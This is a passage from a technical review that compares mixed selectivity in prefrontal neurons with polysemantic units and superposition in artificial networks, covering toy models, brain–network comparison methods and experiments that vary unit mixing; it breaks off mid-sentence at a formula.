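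The output layer reads each feature by taking a weighted sum of the two units' activations, with the feature's direction as the weights. For the table, we assume that each feature is either fully present or absent, and we count it as detected when its sum exceeds 0.5.

| Features present | Sum for 1 | Sum for 2 | Sum for 3 | Sum for 4 | Sum for 5 | Features reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
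| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The readout is correct for single features and neighbouring pairs. When features 1 and 3 occur together, however, they produce activity in the direction of feature 2, so the readout indicates feature 2 instead of features 1 and 3. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, such errors affect only about 1% of inputs. A network that represented only two of the five features, with one unit each, would make errors on about 14%.

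*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same ambiguity with colours. If red, green and blue point to the corners of a triangle in two dimensions, a dark red and a salmon pink produce the same activity. Limiting each colour to at most two of the three components removes the ambiguity, but the code can no longer represent salmon or white.

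Each hidden unit in the pentagon network adds up its separate responses to the five features, with no interaction terms, so neuroscientists would say it has linear mixed selectivity. The activity patterns for all 32 combinations of features lie on a plane. If each feature had its own unit, the patterns would span five dimensions.

#### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, with one hidden unit and two independent features, each present with probability *p*. The unit's activity is +1 if only the first feature is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if both or neither are. Applying a ReLU to the activity recovers the first feature, and applying one to the negated activity recovers the second. Recovery fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability *p*².

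The ReLU decoder explains a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance. The best decoder without a nonlinearity explains half of that variance at every *p*, because the two features contribute equally to the variance of the unit's activity.

| How often each feature is present | Variance explained with ReLU | Best linear decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 89% | 50% |
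| 1% | 99% | 50% |

The linear decoder in this comparison has to reproduce a feature's value with a weighted sum alone, while the linear readout in the neuroscientists' argument also compares the sum with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, that readout would detect the first feature as well as the ReLU does. The same code can therefore look poor to a researcher who fits a linear regression and good to one who trains a classifier.

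#### Few variables or many features

Packing doesn't bring the advantages of nonlinear mixing, as the same two features show. A linear readout could perform six of the seven dichotomies from two pure units, as in the earlier example with objects and rules. It can perform only two from the single shared unit, because that unit's activity is the same when both features are present as when neither is.

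Nonlinear mixing spreads a few variables over more dimensions than pure units would use, whereas superposition represents many features in fewer dimensions than they would need if each had its own. The table compares nonlinear mixing with superposition that only stores features, as in these small networks.

| | Nonlinear mixed selectivity | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| What the population represents | A few variables, each with a value in every condition | Many features, most of them absent from any one input |
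| Where the nonlinearity matters | In the mixed neurons | In the readout |
| Gain | More dichotomies for a linear readout | More features stored |
| Main sources of error | Noise, and poor generalization to untrained conditions | Other features present at the same time |

Task variables are poorly suited to packing because they always have a value. Every trial of the recall task includes both objects, so a code that fails when both are present would fail on every trial. Two equally common values correspond to the first row of the previous table, where the ReLU decoder does no better than always guessing the average.

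Noise and interference also have different remedies. Adding neurons with independent noise lets a readout average the noise away. Interference occurs even without noise, and reducing it requires more dimensions, rarer features or a better decoder. Shi and colleagues note that a decoder that searches for the few features that best explain the activity can need far fewer units than one that uses a single set of readout weights. The losses that Orhan and Ma found from averaging stimuli don't carry over directly to polysemantic units, because their decoders could not use a threshold to suppress interference.

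According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues, superposition requires far fewer active features than units, and far fewer units than features. In their model, a ReLU readout can recover almost all random sets of active features from *d* units if the expected number active is at most on the order of *d* divided by the logarithm of the total number of features. They guarantee recovery of every possible set of a given size only for sets of up to about √*d* active features.

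### How the choice of features changes the label

Whether a neuron counts as mixed-selective depends on which variables researchers choose, as the earlier examples of praise and illusory tilt showed. A neuron that responds to the exclusive-or of colour and shape mixes those two variables but is purely selective for the learned rule.

This kind of relabelling works for any neuron. The nonlinear neuron in the first table of invented firing rates fires at 2 + 4*x* + 3*y* − 8*xy*, where *x* is 1 for object B and *y* is 1 for rule 2. If "object B under rule 2" counts as a feature with the value *xy*, the neuron's rate is a weighted sum of three features, with no interaction term. Elhage and colleagues expect the features of trained networks to be nonlinear functions of the input, and point out that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. A unit that only adds up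 its features can therefore be a nonlinear mixture of simpler properties.

How rare a feature is also depends on how the task variables are described. The first object in the recall task can be described as one variable with four values, or as four features that are each present in a quarter of trials. The second description makes the code look sparser. Its features also never occur together, which is when overlap between their representations does the least harm.

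Relabelling does not move the points in activity space, so the four conditions of the invented example still form a tetrahedron, and a linear readout can still perform all seven dichotomies. Measurements on a fixed set of conditions, such as dimensionality, are therefore safer for comparing brains with artificial networks than counts of mixed or polysemantic units.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a way that labels can make units in language models polysemantic. Inputs that seem to involve different concepts may share a word. For example, a unit that activates on texts about baseball and texts about cave animals may be responding to "bat" in both. The unit counts as polysemantic if features are labeled by topic, but monosemantic if they are labeled by word form.

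The same question arises with recordings from people. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. The neuron's selectivity is mixed if the variable is the person, but may be pure if the variable is the television series.

Learning the set of features from the network doesn't fully solve the problem. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activity patterns as sums of a few directions drawn from a large learned set, and researchers often treat those directions as the features. The theory in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) predicts that a sparse autoencoder's own units can become polysemantic when features often occur together. Features can occur together often without being correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present in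 90% of inputs occur together in 81% of them.

Some overlap reflects real relations among features, so separating the features would discard information. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts overlap between unrelated features with overlap between related ones. Marine biology and abstract algebra rarely appear in the same text, so a network can save space by representing them along shared dimensions. The days of the week may share dimensions because the network represents their cyclic order. Polysemantic units that represent related features in this way could be part of a meaningful code, even if each responds additively.

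### Testing whether a unit represents a combination

Some polysemantic units might respond to combinations of features as many prefrontal neurons do. A researcher could test this by presenting each of two features alone, both together and neither, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and then calculating the interaction term. For example, a unit might receive an input of 3 from poetry and 2 from dice, subtract a threshold from the total, and output the result, or zero if the result is negative.

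| Threshold | Neither | Poetry only | Dice only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0, the unit is polysemantic and purely additive. With a threshold of 3, it responds only to text that contains both poetry and dice, so an interpretability researcher might call it a monosemantic unit for poems about dice. A physiologist using poetry and dice as task variables would call the same unit nonlinear. A search limited to polysemantic units would therefore miss the most specialized conjunctions, because they don't look polysemantic.

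The middle row shows why a nonzero interaction isn't enough. The unit responds to each feature separately, and its interaction may be only a by-product of the threshold. Tye and colleagues consider such interactions almost unavoidable.

Researchers have to intervene on the unit to show that the network uses the combination. They could replace the unit's response to both features with the sum of its separate responses, here 3 instead of 4, and leave its other responses unchanged. If the network uses the combination, outputs that depend on it should get worse, while outputs that depend on poetry or dice alone should change little. Physiologists can't yet do this to a prefrontal neuron, but in an artificial network it requires a small change to the program.

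The test should also use inputs like those in the network's training data. If poetry and dice almost never appeared together there, training did little to shape the network's response to the combination, so that response may be arbitrary. Superposition works best for features that seldom occur together, and a unit that detects their combination would seldom be useful.

### Computing with more features than units

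So far superposition has only stored features. Networks also have to compute with them, and here superposition comes closest to nonlinear mixed selectivity.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which could be positive or negative. Computing this separately for one feature takes two ReLU units, one for positive values and one for negative values. When features were rare, a network could learn the task with fewer hidden units than features by sharing units between them. In one of these circuits, as Shi and colleagues describe it, a feature can activate an unrelated output, which another unit then suppresses. If the suppression pushes that output below zero, the ReLU at the output sets it to zero.

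In this task, the network computes a separate function of each feature, so any interaction between features in the shared units is an error that the rest of the circuit has to cancel. Nonlinear mixed selectivity is useful because the interaction carries information, so a network that computes combinations of features is a closer parallel.

#### All pairs of features

Hänni and colleagues (2024), whose construction Shi and colleagues review, designed a layer that detects every pair of features using far fewer units than there are pairs. Each unit receives input from a random subset of the features, all with a weight of 1, and subtracts 1 from the total before applying a ReLU, so it outputs zero unless at least two of its features are present. A readout detects whether two particular features are present together by averaging the units connected to both.

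Suppose there are 10,000 features, 40,000 units, and a 5% chance that any feature connects to any unit. About 100 units connect to both features of a given pair. When four features are present, the average output of those units is about 1.1 if both members of the pair are among the four, 0.15 if only one is, and about 0.01 if neither is. A threshold of 0.5 easily separates the first case from the other two. A layer with one unit per pair would need almost 50 million units.

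These units are randomly wired, respond to many combinations and have large interaction terms. They closely resemble the randomly connected neurons in Rigotti and colleagues' 2010 model, and a linear readout can use them for the same reason. Their inputs differ in that the construction works only when just a few of the 10,000 features are present at once, because every additional feature activates more units by coincidence.

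Hänni and colleagues prove that such layers exist for a very large number of features. The width their proof guarantees isn't practical, because it grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, that factor alone is about 25 billion. The proof also doesn't show that training would find these weights.

#### Storage is cheaper than computation

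Shi and colleagues also review a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) that distinguishes storing features from computing them. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width *m* if only a few are active at a time. But for a network whose parameters can be set to compute any chosen list of pairwise feature combinations, the length of that list can grow only about as fast as *m*²/log *m*, assuming a fixed number of layers and limited precision in each weight.

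Doubling the width therefore roughly squares the number of features the layer can store, but at most roughly quadruples the number of combinations it can compute. The limit applies to networks that must be able to compute any list in the family, and one particular list may need fewer units. Still, a network that represents a very large number of features in superposition can't necessarily compute a comparable number of arbitrary combinations of them.

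#### Evidence from trained networks

Trained networks provide less certain evidence. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. This network had a lower error than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had units.

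Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the network's design added a linear mixture of the features to the target. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained networks on the clean task. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When they instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, the network spread its error evenly over all 100 features.

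In that network, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. In every pair of features tested, moving the first feature's activity onto the second's units switched the output to the second feature. Polysemantic units were thus essential to how this network worked, but whether training produced them depended on the error measure used. The task again required no combinations.

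Adler and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on formulas made of pairwise combinations of rare features, and found patterns in the signs of the weights that route particular inputs to particular outputs.

Researchers can also easily find combinations that a network doesn't use. Hänni and colleagues showed that even a suitable random layer makes every pairwise combination readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√*m*. Decoding "poetry and dice" from a layer therefore doesn't show that training put the combination there or that later layers depend on it. The same caution applies to the random mixing that Wójcik and colleagues recorded early in learning.

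### What the analogy can support

The best argument for applying the brain findings to artificial networks is based on how those networks are built. Most of their hidden units apply a nonlinear function to a sum of many inputs, which is how random wiring produces neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity. The next layer first takes weighted sums of those units' outputs, as a linear readout does. Units that seem to respond to unrelated things could therefore supply the dimensions that the next layer needs to compute combinations. If so, removing the mixture to make the units easier to understand would damage the network.

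Brains and artificial networks both represent concepts through combinations of active neurons, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest that representing a lot of information in compressed form may help explain why both are so capable. In both, one unit's activity can be ambiguous while the population's is clear, and an experimenter who labels units one at a time can miss what the population encodes. The usefulness of a code also depends on the readout in both systems.

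Neuroscientists argue that nonlinear mixed selectivity is useful because it expands the dimensionality of the neural representation. This argument applies to polysemantic units only if they respond to interactions among features that occur together, and later layers use those interactions. A label such as "responds to poetry and dice" does not show that either condition holds. The argument gives no reason to expect a benefit from the mixture if the unit's responses to the features simply add up, if the overlap is an accident of the starting weights, or if a rotation would separate the features.

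Polysemantic units may still benefit a network even if the interactions between their features are not useful. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, sharing units among features let the network represent features it would otherwise have dropped. This benefit comes from compression, and recordings that show high dimensionality in the prefrontal cortex are not evidence for it.

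## Brain recordings and artificial networks analysed by the same methods

Most comparisons between mixed-selective neurons and polysemantic units draw on separate experiments on brains and artificial networks, which used different tasks and measures. Several research groups have instead applied the same analysis to both systems, mainly in vision, because monkeys, people and networks can all process the same images. They mainly ask whether features align with single neurons or with directions that combine many neurons.

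### Scoring neurons and directions by their top images

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) introduces an automatic score for how easy a neuron is to interpret. The score is the average similarity among the five images that activate the neuron most, so a neuron whose top images all show keyboards scores higher than one whose top images show cats and cars. The same calculation works for any direction in activity space, since a weighted sum of neurons' activities also ranks the images. The researchers mainly measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares a trained image network's responses to the two images.

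Klindt and colleagues checked the image-similarity measure LPIPS against an earlier experiment on ResNet50, a widely used image network. In that experiment, people saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The automatic version chose the new image that most resembled one of the nine strong ones. Its agreement with the human choices reached an AUC of 0.71 at best, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The match was good only in early layers, so they focused on an early layer.

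That layer had 256 units and was part of a ResNet50 trained to sort small photographs into ten categories. The *k*-means algorithm grouped the images by the activity they evoked, and the centre of each group defined a direction. These directions scored −0.0159 on average, against −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder, and single units scored lower than either. The scale is arbitrary, so the scores can be used to rank the three, but not to judge how large the differences would seem to a person.

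The researchers then applied the method to three sets of brain recordings.

| Recording | Sample | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior temporal cortex, macaques | 449 sites | 1,379 faces and objects |
| A face-selective area, macaques | 159 neurons | 2,100 human and monkey faces |
| Visual cortex, people (fMRI) | 8 people, over 16 areas | 9,000 to 10,000 |

In all three, the cluster directions were easier to interpret than single neurons or, for fMRI, single voxels (small cubes of tissue). The directions also matched better across people and scanning sessions than voxels did. An earlier analysis of the face-area recordings had concluded that individual neurons encode separate factors of the images. Klindt and colleagues found that clusters matched those factors better than individual neurons did, and took the results as a sign that the brain may use superposition.

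#### Clearer directions without superposition

A combination of neurons can score higher than the individual neurons even when every neuron is pure. Suppose one neuron responds to red and another to squares, and the images show red or blue circles and squares. The top images for the first neuron are all red, but only half are squares, so two of them share 75% of their properties on average. The top images for the sum of the two neurons are all red squares, which share all their properties. Clustering would find the direction corresponding to this sum, although no features overlap.

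Averaging also reduces noise. If half the variance of a neuron's response is noise, its responses in two sessions have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging 25 such neurons with the same tuning and independent noise raises the correlation to 0.96. Any direction that pools many neurons should therefore transfer better across sessions.

The network results raise a similar doubt. Klindt and colleagues found that cluster directions were easier to interpret than single units even before the network was trained. Training changed what the directions represented, from simple properties such as colour towards object categories. But an untrained network can't have learned to pack features together, so the advantage of directions over units isn't evidence of learned packing. The main analysis also used 256 directions for 256 units, which is enough to describe a rotated code without any overlap.

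Recording only some of the neurons adds a problem that is specific to brains. A population of 1,000 neurons could represent 1,000 features along perpendicular directions, each spread over all the neurons. Recording 100 of those neurons would project the directions into 100 dimensions, where the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.1 in magnitude. The recorded sample would then be in superposition even though the whole population is not. Voxels make it even harder to infer whether the population is in superposition, because each voxel sums the activity of many neurons.

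### Learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions called a dictionary, and other methods can learn one too. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this approach with human judges on a larger scale. They compared 80 units in ResNet50 and 80 in VGG16, an older image network, with directions from a dictionary that allows only positive weights. Across 16,835 responses, the 481 participants recognized the pattern shared by a direction's top images more reliably than the pattern shared by a unit's. The advantage grew in deeper layers, where the LPIPS score had agreed less well with people. Colin and colleagues also found a confound related to the images' meaning in the earlier human experiment that Klindt and colleagues had used as their benchmark, and added a control for it.

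Fitting a dictionary of features to brain activity takes far more data than most experiments provide. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, judged voxel data too limited to train reliable sparse autoencoders, so they applied the autoencoders only to the artificial networks. They then tested whether the resulting codes predicted brain activity better than the networks' own units did. The brain data came from high-level visual areas of four people who had each seen 10,000 images three times.

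Prediction of the voxel responses improved by 13.9% for ResNet50 and by 3.5% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. These figures are for one person, and the other three showed a similar pattern. Longon and colleagues caution that the autoencoder may have constructed new representations instead of separating existing ones. They are also unsure whether brains use superposition at all, although they see some signs of it in earlier decompositions of voxel data, one of which isolated a response to food.

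*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) comes closer to neural recordings by applying sparse autoencoders to a transformer that had learned to model activity in the visual cortex. The features they find therefore describe the model's internal activity, and the model may combine the neurons' signals in ways that the brain does not.

### Rotating one system to test its axes

The rotation test measures whether rotating one system's activity makes it match another system less well. If only directions mattered, the choice of axes would be arbitrary and rotation would not worsen the match. Suppose two systems each have one unit for feature 1 and one for feature 2, and the features are independent and equally variable. Each unit in one system then correlates perfectly with a unit in the other. Rotating the first system's activity by 45 degrees leaves every distance between its activity patterns unchanged, but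 lowers the best correlation between single units across the two systems to 0.71.

*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that representational axes, which it calls privileged, agree between individuals, between networks of different designs, and between networks and brains that process the same sense. In the paper's analysis, these axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to downstream areas, and they improve generalization under biologically realistic constraints.

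de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, extended the test to 12 language models. They studied the residual stream, the running total of activity that each layer reads and adds to. For every unit or voxel in the target system, they found the best-correlated model unit on one set of sentences and measured the correlation on others. They then repeated the procedure with randomly rotated models.

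| Target | Original axes | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Language regions of the brain, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Language regions of the brain, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

All 12 models matched the brain data better with their original axes than with random rotations, but the effect is small. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about half a percent of a voxel's variance. The original axes also better matched linguistic features such as well-formedness and emotional tone. A rotation chosen to maximize the match outperformed the original axes on every target, by a wide margin for other models and linguistic features and a smaller one for the brain. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical". They note that in sensory areas and vision networks, the original axes come much closer to matching as well as the best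 rotation does, and suggest that language may lie nearer to mixed selectivity.

Training produces most of the effect. In pairs of models that differed only in random seed and training data order, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 afterwards. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that such agreement arises generally because the constraints of a hard task force networks and brains towards the same single-unit axes. But de Varda and colleagues point out that this kind of explanation depends on a nonlinearity at each unit, which the residual stream lacks. They suggest that the stream's axes may inherit their tuning from the units that feed into it, or reflect the optimization method.

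A system can have privileged axes even if its units are mixed. If each system in the earlier example had one unit that followed the sum of the two features and one that followed their difference, all four units would be mixed, but they would still match perfectly before the rotation and reach only 0.71 after it. The test shows that units in different systems share a tuning profile, which may be a mixture. It therefore doesn't contradict Klindt and colleagues, who compared the units with directions that are easier to interpret, rather than with random ones.

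*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* also found limits to the agreement between brains. Only about the first ten dimensions of activity had a shared spatial layout across people. Most of the information lay in further dimensions that became visible only after each person's data were rotated separately, although imperfect anatomical alignment may have hidden some of the agreement.

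### How the same features can look different

Many comparisons ignore single units. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similar a system's responses are for each pair of stimuli, then correlates these similarities across two systems. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related. Rotating a system's activity changes neither measure. Superposition is harder to handle because it alters the distances between activity patterns.

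Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out the effect for activity that is a weighted sum of uncorrelated features with equal variance. Let *Aᵢⱼ* be the inner product of the directions for features *i* and *j* in one system, and *Bᵢⱼ* the same quantity in the other. With enough stimuli, RSA and the linear form of CKA both approach

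score = Σ*AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ* / √(Σ*Aᵢⱼ*² · Σ*Bᵢⱼ*²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of features, including each feature with itself. The score depends on how the features overlap as well as on which features the systems represent.

This can be misleading, as a case with three features shows. In one system, features 1 and 2 push the same neuron in opposite directions, and feature 3 has its own neuron. In the other, features 1 and 3 share a neuron, and feature 2 has its own. The systems score only 0.6, even though a readout with a threshold can recover every feature from either one, provided the two features that share a neuron don't occur together.

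| Pair of systems | Features in common | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons for all three features in both | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Two neurons in each, with different features sharing | 3 of 3 | 0.60 |
| Separate neurons, but one system lacks feature 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.82 |

Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with about 1,000 features, where systems with identical features could score lower than systems that shared only some features. For 1,000 features and independent random weights, their formula gives an expected score of about 0.09 with 100 neurons and 0.23 with 300. With 1,000 neurons the expected score is still only 0.5, because random weights stretch activity more in some directions than in others. A low score alone is therefore not a sign of superposition.

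#### Recovering the shared features

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the hidden similarity could be recovered. They trained pairs of networks to compress 1,024 known features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time, and to reconstruct them from the compressed activity. The networks in each pair started from different random weights. As the number of neurons fell, a linear regression became worse at predicting one network's activity from the other's. When the regression used the first network's reconstructed features instead, its score stayed near 1 until there were too few neurons to recover the features reliably. By the rule of thumb the researchers used, that point is about 110 neurons for 32 active features.

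The high score is unsurprising because the second network's activity was designed to be a weighted sum of the same features. A harder version of the test used sparse autoencoders that were given only the activity. Their codes still scored well above raw activity, and close to the best possible score when there were enough neurons.

The last test compared layers of DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained image networks. In most of 1,260 comparisons, a sparse code from one layer predicted another layer's activity better than the first layer's raw activity did. Liu and colleagues regard this as consistent with superposition in real networks. But they trained the autoencoders jointly, partly to reconstruct each layer's activity from the other's code. This training could improve the predictions even if neither layer was in superposition.

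Longon and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate autoencoder on each network. When they matched individual code elements between two copies of a network, agreement rose in the deep layers of both ResNet50 and the vision transformer but fell in an intermediate layer of ResNet50. Perhaps features in that layer were already separate and the autoencoder only added errors.

Every comparison in both studies includes at least one artificial network. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to brain recordings, which it would only if the recordings fit a sparse linear code closely enough. They also acknowledge that many visual neurons have similar tuning across individuals and even species, so two brains may arrange their features more similarly than the theory assumes.

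### Prefrontal activity and the geometry of language models

None of these studies fitted a dictionary to single neurons from the prefrontal cortex or hippocampus. The language regions that de Varda and colleagues analysed include parts of the frontal lobe, but fMRI can't show what individual neurons there respond to.

Comparisons that do involve prefrontal activity have mostly used small networks trained on laboratory tasks. In *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, trained networks represented two locations in perpendicular planes before a cue and in nearly parallel planes after it. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* found that people whose dorsolateral prefrontal activity kept two tasks on more nearly perpendicular axes also separated the tasks better in their judgements (rank correlation 0.38).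 These results concern how a population arranges task information, whether or not its units are polysemantic.

The methods applied to both systems also leave out the interaction term. Klindt and colleagues searched for weighted sums of neurons that isolate a feature, while Liu and colleagues assumed that activity is a weighted sum of features. Even clear evidence of superposition in the brain would therefore reveal little about nonlinear mixing. Overall similarity scores can easily miss interactions too. *Representation Biases* notes that linear features tend to dominate activity in large language models, although many nonlinear features are also weakly represented.

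Measuring shattering dimensionality and cross-condition generalization would address the question more directly. Bernardi and colleagues measured both in a small network trained on handwritten digits, but de Varda and colleagues used neither in their 12 language models, and none of the other comparisons applies them to polysemantic layers of a language model. A researcher could apply them to such layers using sentences that vary independently in three two-valued properties, such as tense, number and topic. A high shattering score alone would be weak evidence of nonlinear mixing, since additive codes can also score highly. The researcher would learn more by measuring how far the score falls after subtracting the interactions from the activity, as Rigotti and colleagues did with monkey neurons.

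## Experiments that change how much artificial units mix

Researchers can train two versions of an artificial network, one whose units mix more than the other's, and compare how well they perform. Physiologists have no comparable way to change mixing in a monkey performing a task, so these experiments are the most direct evidence on whether mixing is useful.

Earlier studies mostly deleted single units from trained networks and measured the damage, and they disagreed about whether selective units matter. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that deleting a unit may do little harm if other units carry the same information. They add that the rest of the network learned with the deleted unit in place, so the damage doesn't show whether a network has to learn selective units at all. Changing the units during training avoids both problems.

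The outcome still depends on what the researchers hold constant, such as the number of neurons or the amount of computation. A network whose units mix less may need more of either, so it can look better than a network whose units mix more in one comparison and worse in another.

### Penalizing and rewarding class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos kept the neurons and weights of each network the same and changed only what training rewarded. Their networks sorted photographs into classes such as "dog" or "truck". For each unit they calculated a selectivity index,

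SI = (*μ*ₘₐₓ − *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ) / (*μ*ₘₐₓ + *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ),

where *μ*ₘₐₓ is the unit's average activity for its preferred class and *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ its average for all the others. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all. Training then minimized the usual classification error minus *α* times the average index, so a negative *α* penalized selectivity and a positive one rewarded it.

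ResNet18, an image network, reached 51.57% accuracy on the Tiny ImageNet photographs without the extra term, with an average selectivity index of 0.35. At *α* = −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. At *α* = −3, the index was 0.12 and accuracy returned to its original level. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy below that level. A smaller network, ResNet20, lost no accuracy on a ten-class task when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when selectivity fell almost to zero. A third network lost about 1% after a tenfold reduction in selectivity.

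Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at *α* = 5. The drop can't be due only to an extra term competing with the classification error during training, because a penalty on selectivity of the same size raised accuracy.

A network could lower the penalty by rotating its activity, which would spread each class over many units without making it harder to read out. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective weighted sum of units. Its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not merely rotated their codes. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it hardly changed, perhaps because these layers are so close to the output, which has to be selective for classes.

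Class selectivity differs from monosemanticity, however. A unit that detects fur responds to cats, dogs and bears, so it has a low selectivity index even though it represents a single feature. Lowering the index may have produced more units like this one rather than units that respond to unrelated features. The experiment also can't test for interactions between classes, because each photograph belongs to only one class. It does show that image networks don't need units dedicated to single classes, and that forcing them to have more such units harms them.

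### Equal loss with different numbers of monosemantic units

To measure monosemanticity itself, researchers need to know a network's features in advance. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) used 512 artificial features, each present in 1/64 of inputs, so about eight were present at a time. A fixed random projection compressed them into 64 numbers. The network had to recover the values of all 512 features from these numbers, using a layer of ReLU neurons.

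The researchers presented each feature alone and divided a neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. A neuron that responds with 3 to one feature and 1 to another scores 0.75. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss, or average error, when trained at different learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training), but they had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. The highest learning rate gave 503 of the 512 features exactly one monosemantic neuron each and another five features two each. Networks trained at the lowest learning rates contained many neurons that responded to a large fraction of the features. Polysemantic units were harmless to these networks but not necessary, and the learning rate determined how many there were.

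Monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which kept them silent when other features caused weak interference. Jermyn and colleagues used this observation to produce such neurons deliberately, by starting every bias near −1 and letting it drift slowly towards zero until the neurons began to respond. Networks trained this way had many monosemantic neurons at every learning rate.

The effect on performance depended on the width of the layer:

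| Neurons in the layer | Loss of the more monosemantic networks |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable from the others |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

In the last row, the neurons outnumber the features, so each feature can have its own neuron. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity is a network's response to having too few neurons. In a second task, in which the network had to compute the absolute value of each feature, solutions with more monosemantic neurons had lower loss.

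Even the most monosemantic networks kept a small group of polysemantic neurons. One set of networks contained exactly 65, one more than the number of input dimensions. Together, these neurons computed a linear function of the input that adjusted the confidence of the network's output. They helped the network by adding up their inputs rather than through interactions between features.

The monosemanticity score can't detect interactions between features, because it uses inputs that each contain only one feature. A neuron that responded only to two features together wouldn't respond to any of those inputs and would score zero.

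### Spreading the same weights over more neurons

Wider layers reduce polysemanticity, but they normally also have more weights, which usually improves performance whether or not the units mix. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant.

The procedure starts with an ordinary network that has almost finished training. It replaces each neuron with two or more copies and divides the original neuron's inputs among them, so that no two copies share an input. Each copy keeps all the original's output connections. These duplicated connections add weights, so the procedure deletes the smallest weights until the network has as many as it started with. The split network and the original then train for the same length of time.

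The main test was a logical task with known features. The task has eight clauses of four inputs each, and the correct answer is "yes" if all four inputs of at least one clause are on. The ideal neuron for a clause has a positive weight from each of its four inputs and a negative bias that keeps it silent unless all four are on.

An unsplit network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy and had clear weight patterns for only four of the clauses. Splitting it so that the inputs of each clause stayed together raised accuracy to 99.4%. Splitting it at random raised accuracy to 88.7%, about half as large a gain.

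The unsplit network had enough neurons to solve the task perfectly, with one neuron per clause. Its poor accuracy therefore reflects the solution that training found, not a limit on what eight neurons can compute. This fits Kong and colleagues' explanation that a neuron receiving the inputs of several clauses gets conflicting adjustments during training, and that splitting makes such conflicts rare. They estimate that randomly splitting each neuron in two reduces the expected number of cases in which one neuron receives two complete clauses by a factor of about 128.

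Random splitting has a cost that becomes important in small networks. The chance that the four inputs of a clause all end up in the same half of a neuron is

(15/31) · (14/30) · (13/29) ≈ 0.10.

With eight neurons to split, each clause has a 43% chance of not being complete in any single neuron, so on average three or four of the eight clauses are left with no neuron that can detect them alone. The network can still combine partial evidence from several neurons, which may explain why accuracy improved by ten points rather than twenty.

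#### Less polysemantic and more nonlinear

Kong and colleagues measured polysemanticity with the capacity of each feature, which compares the strength of its own direction with its overlap with all the others. If *wᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*,

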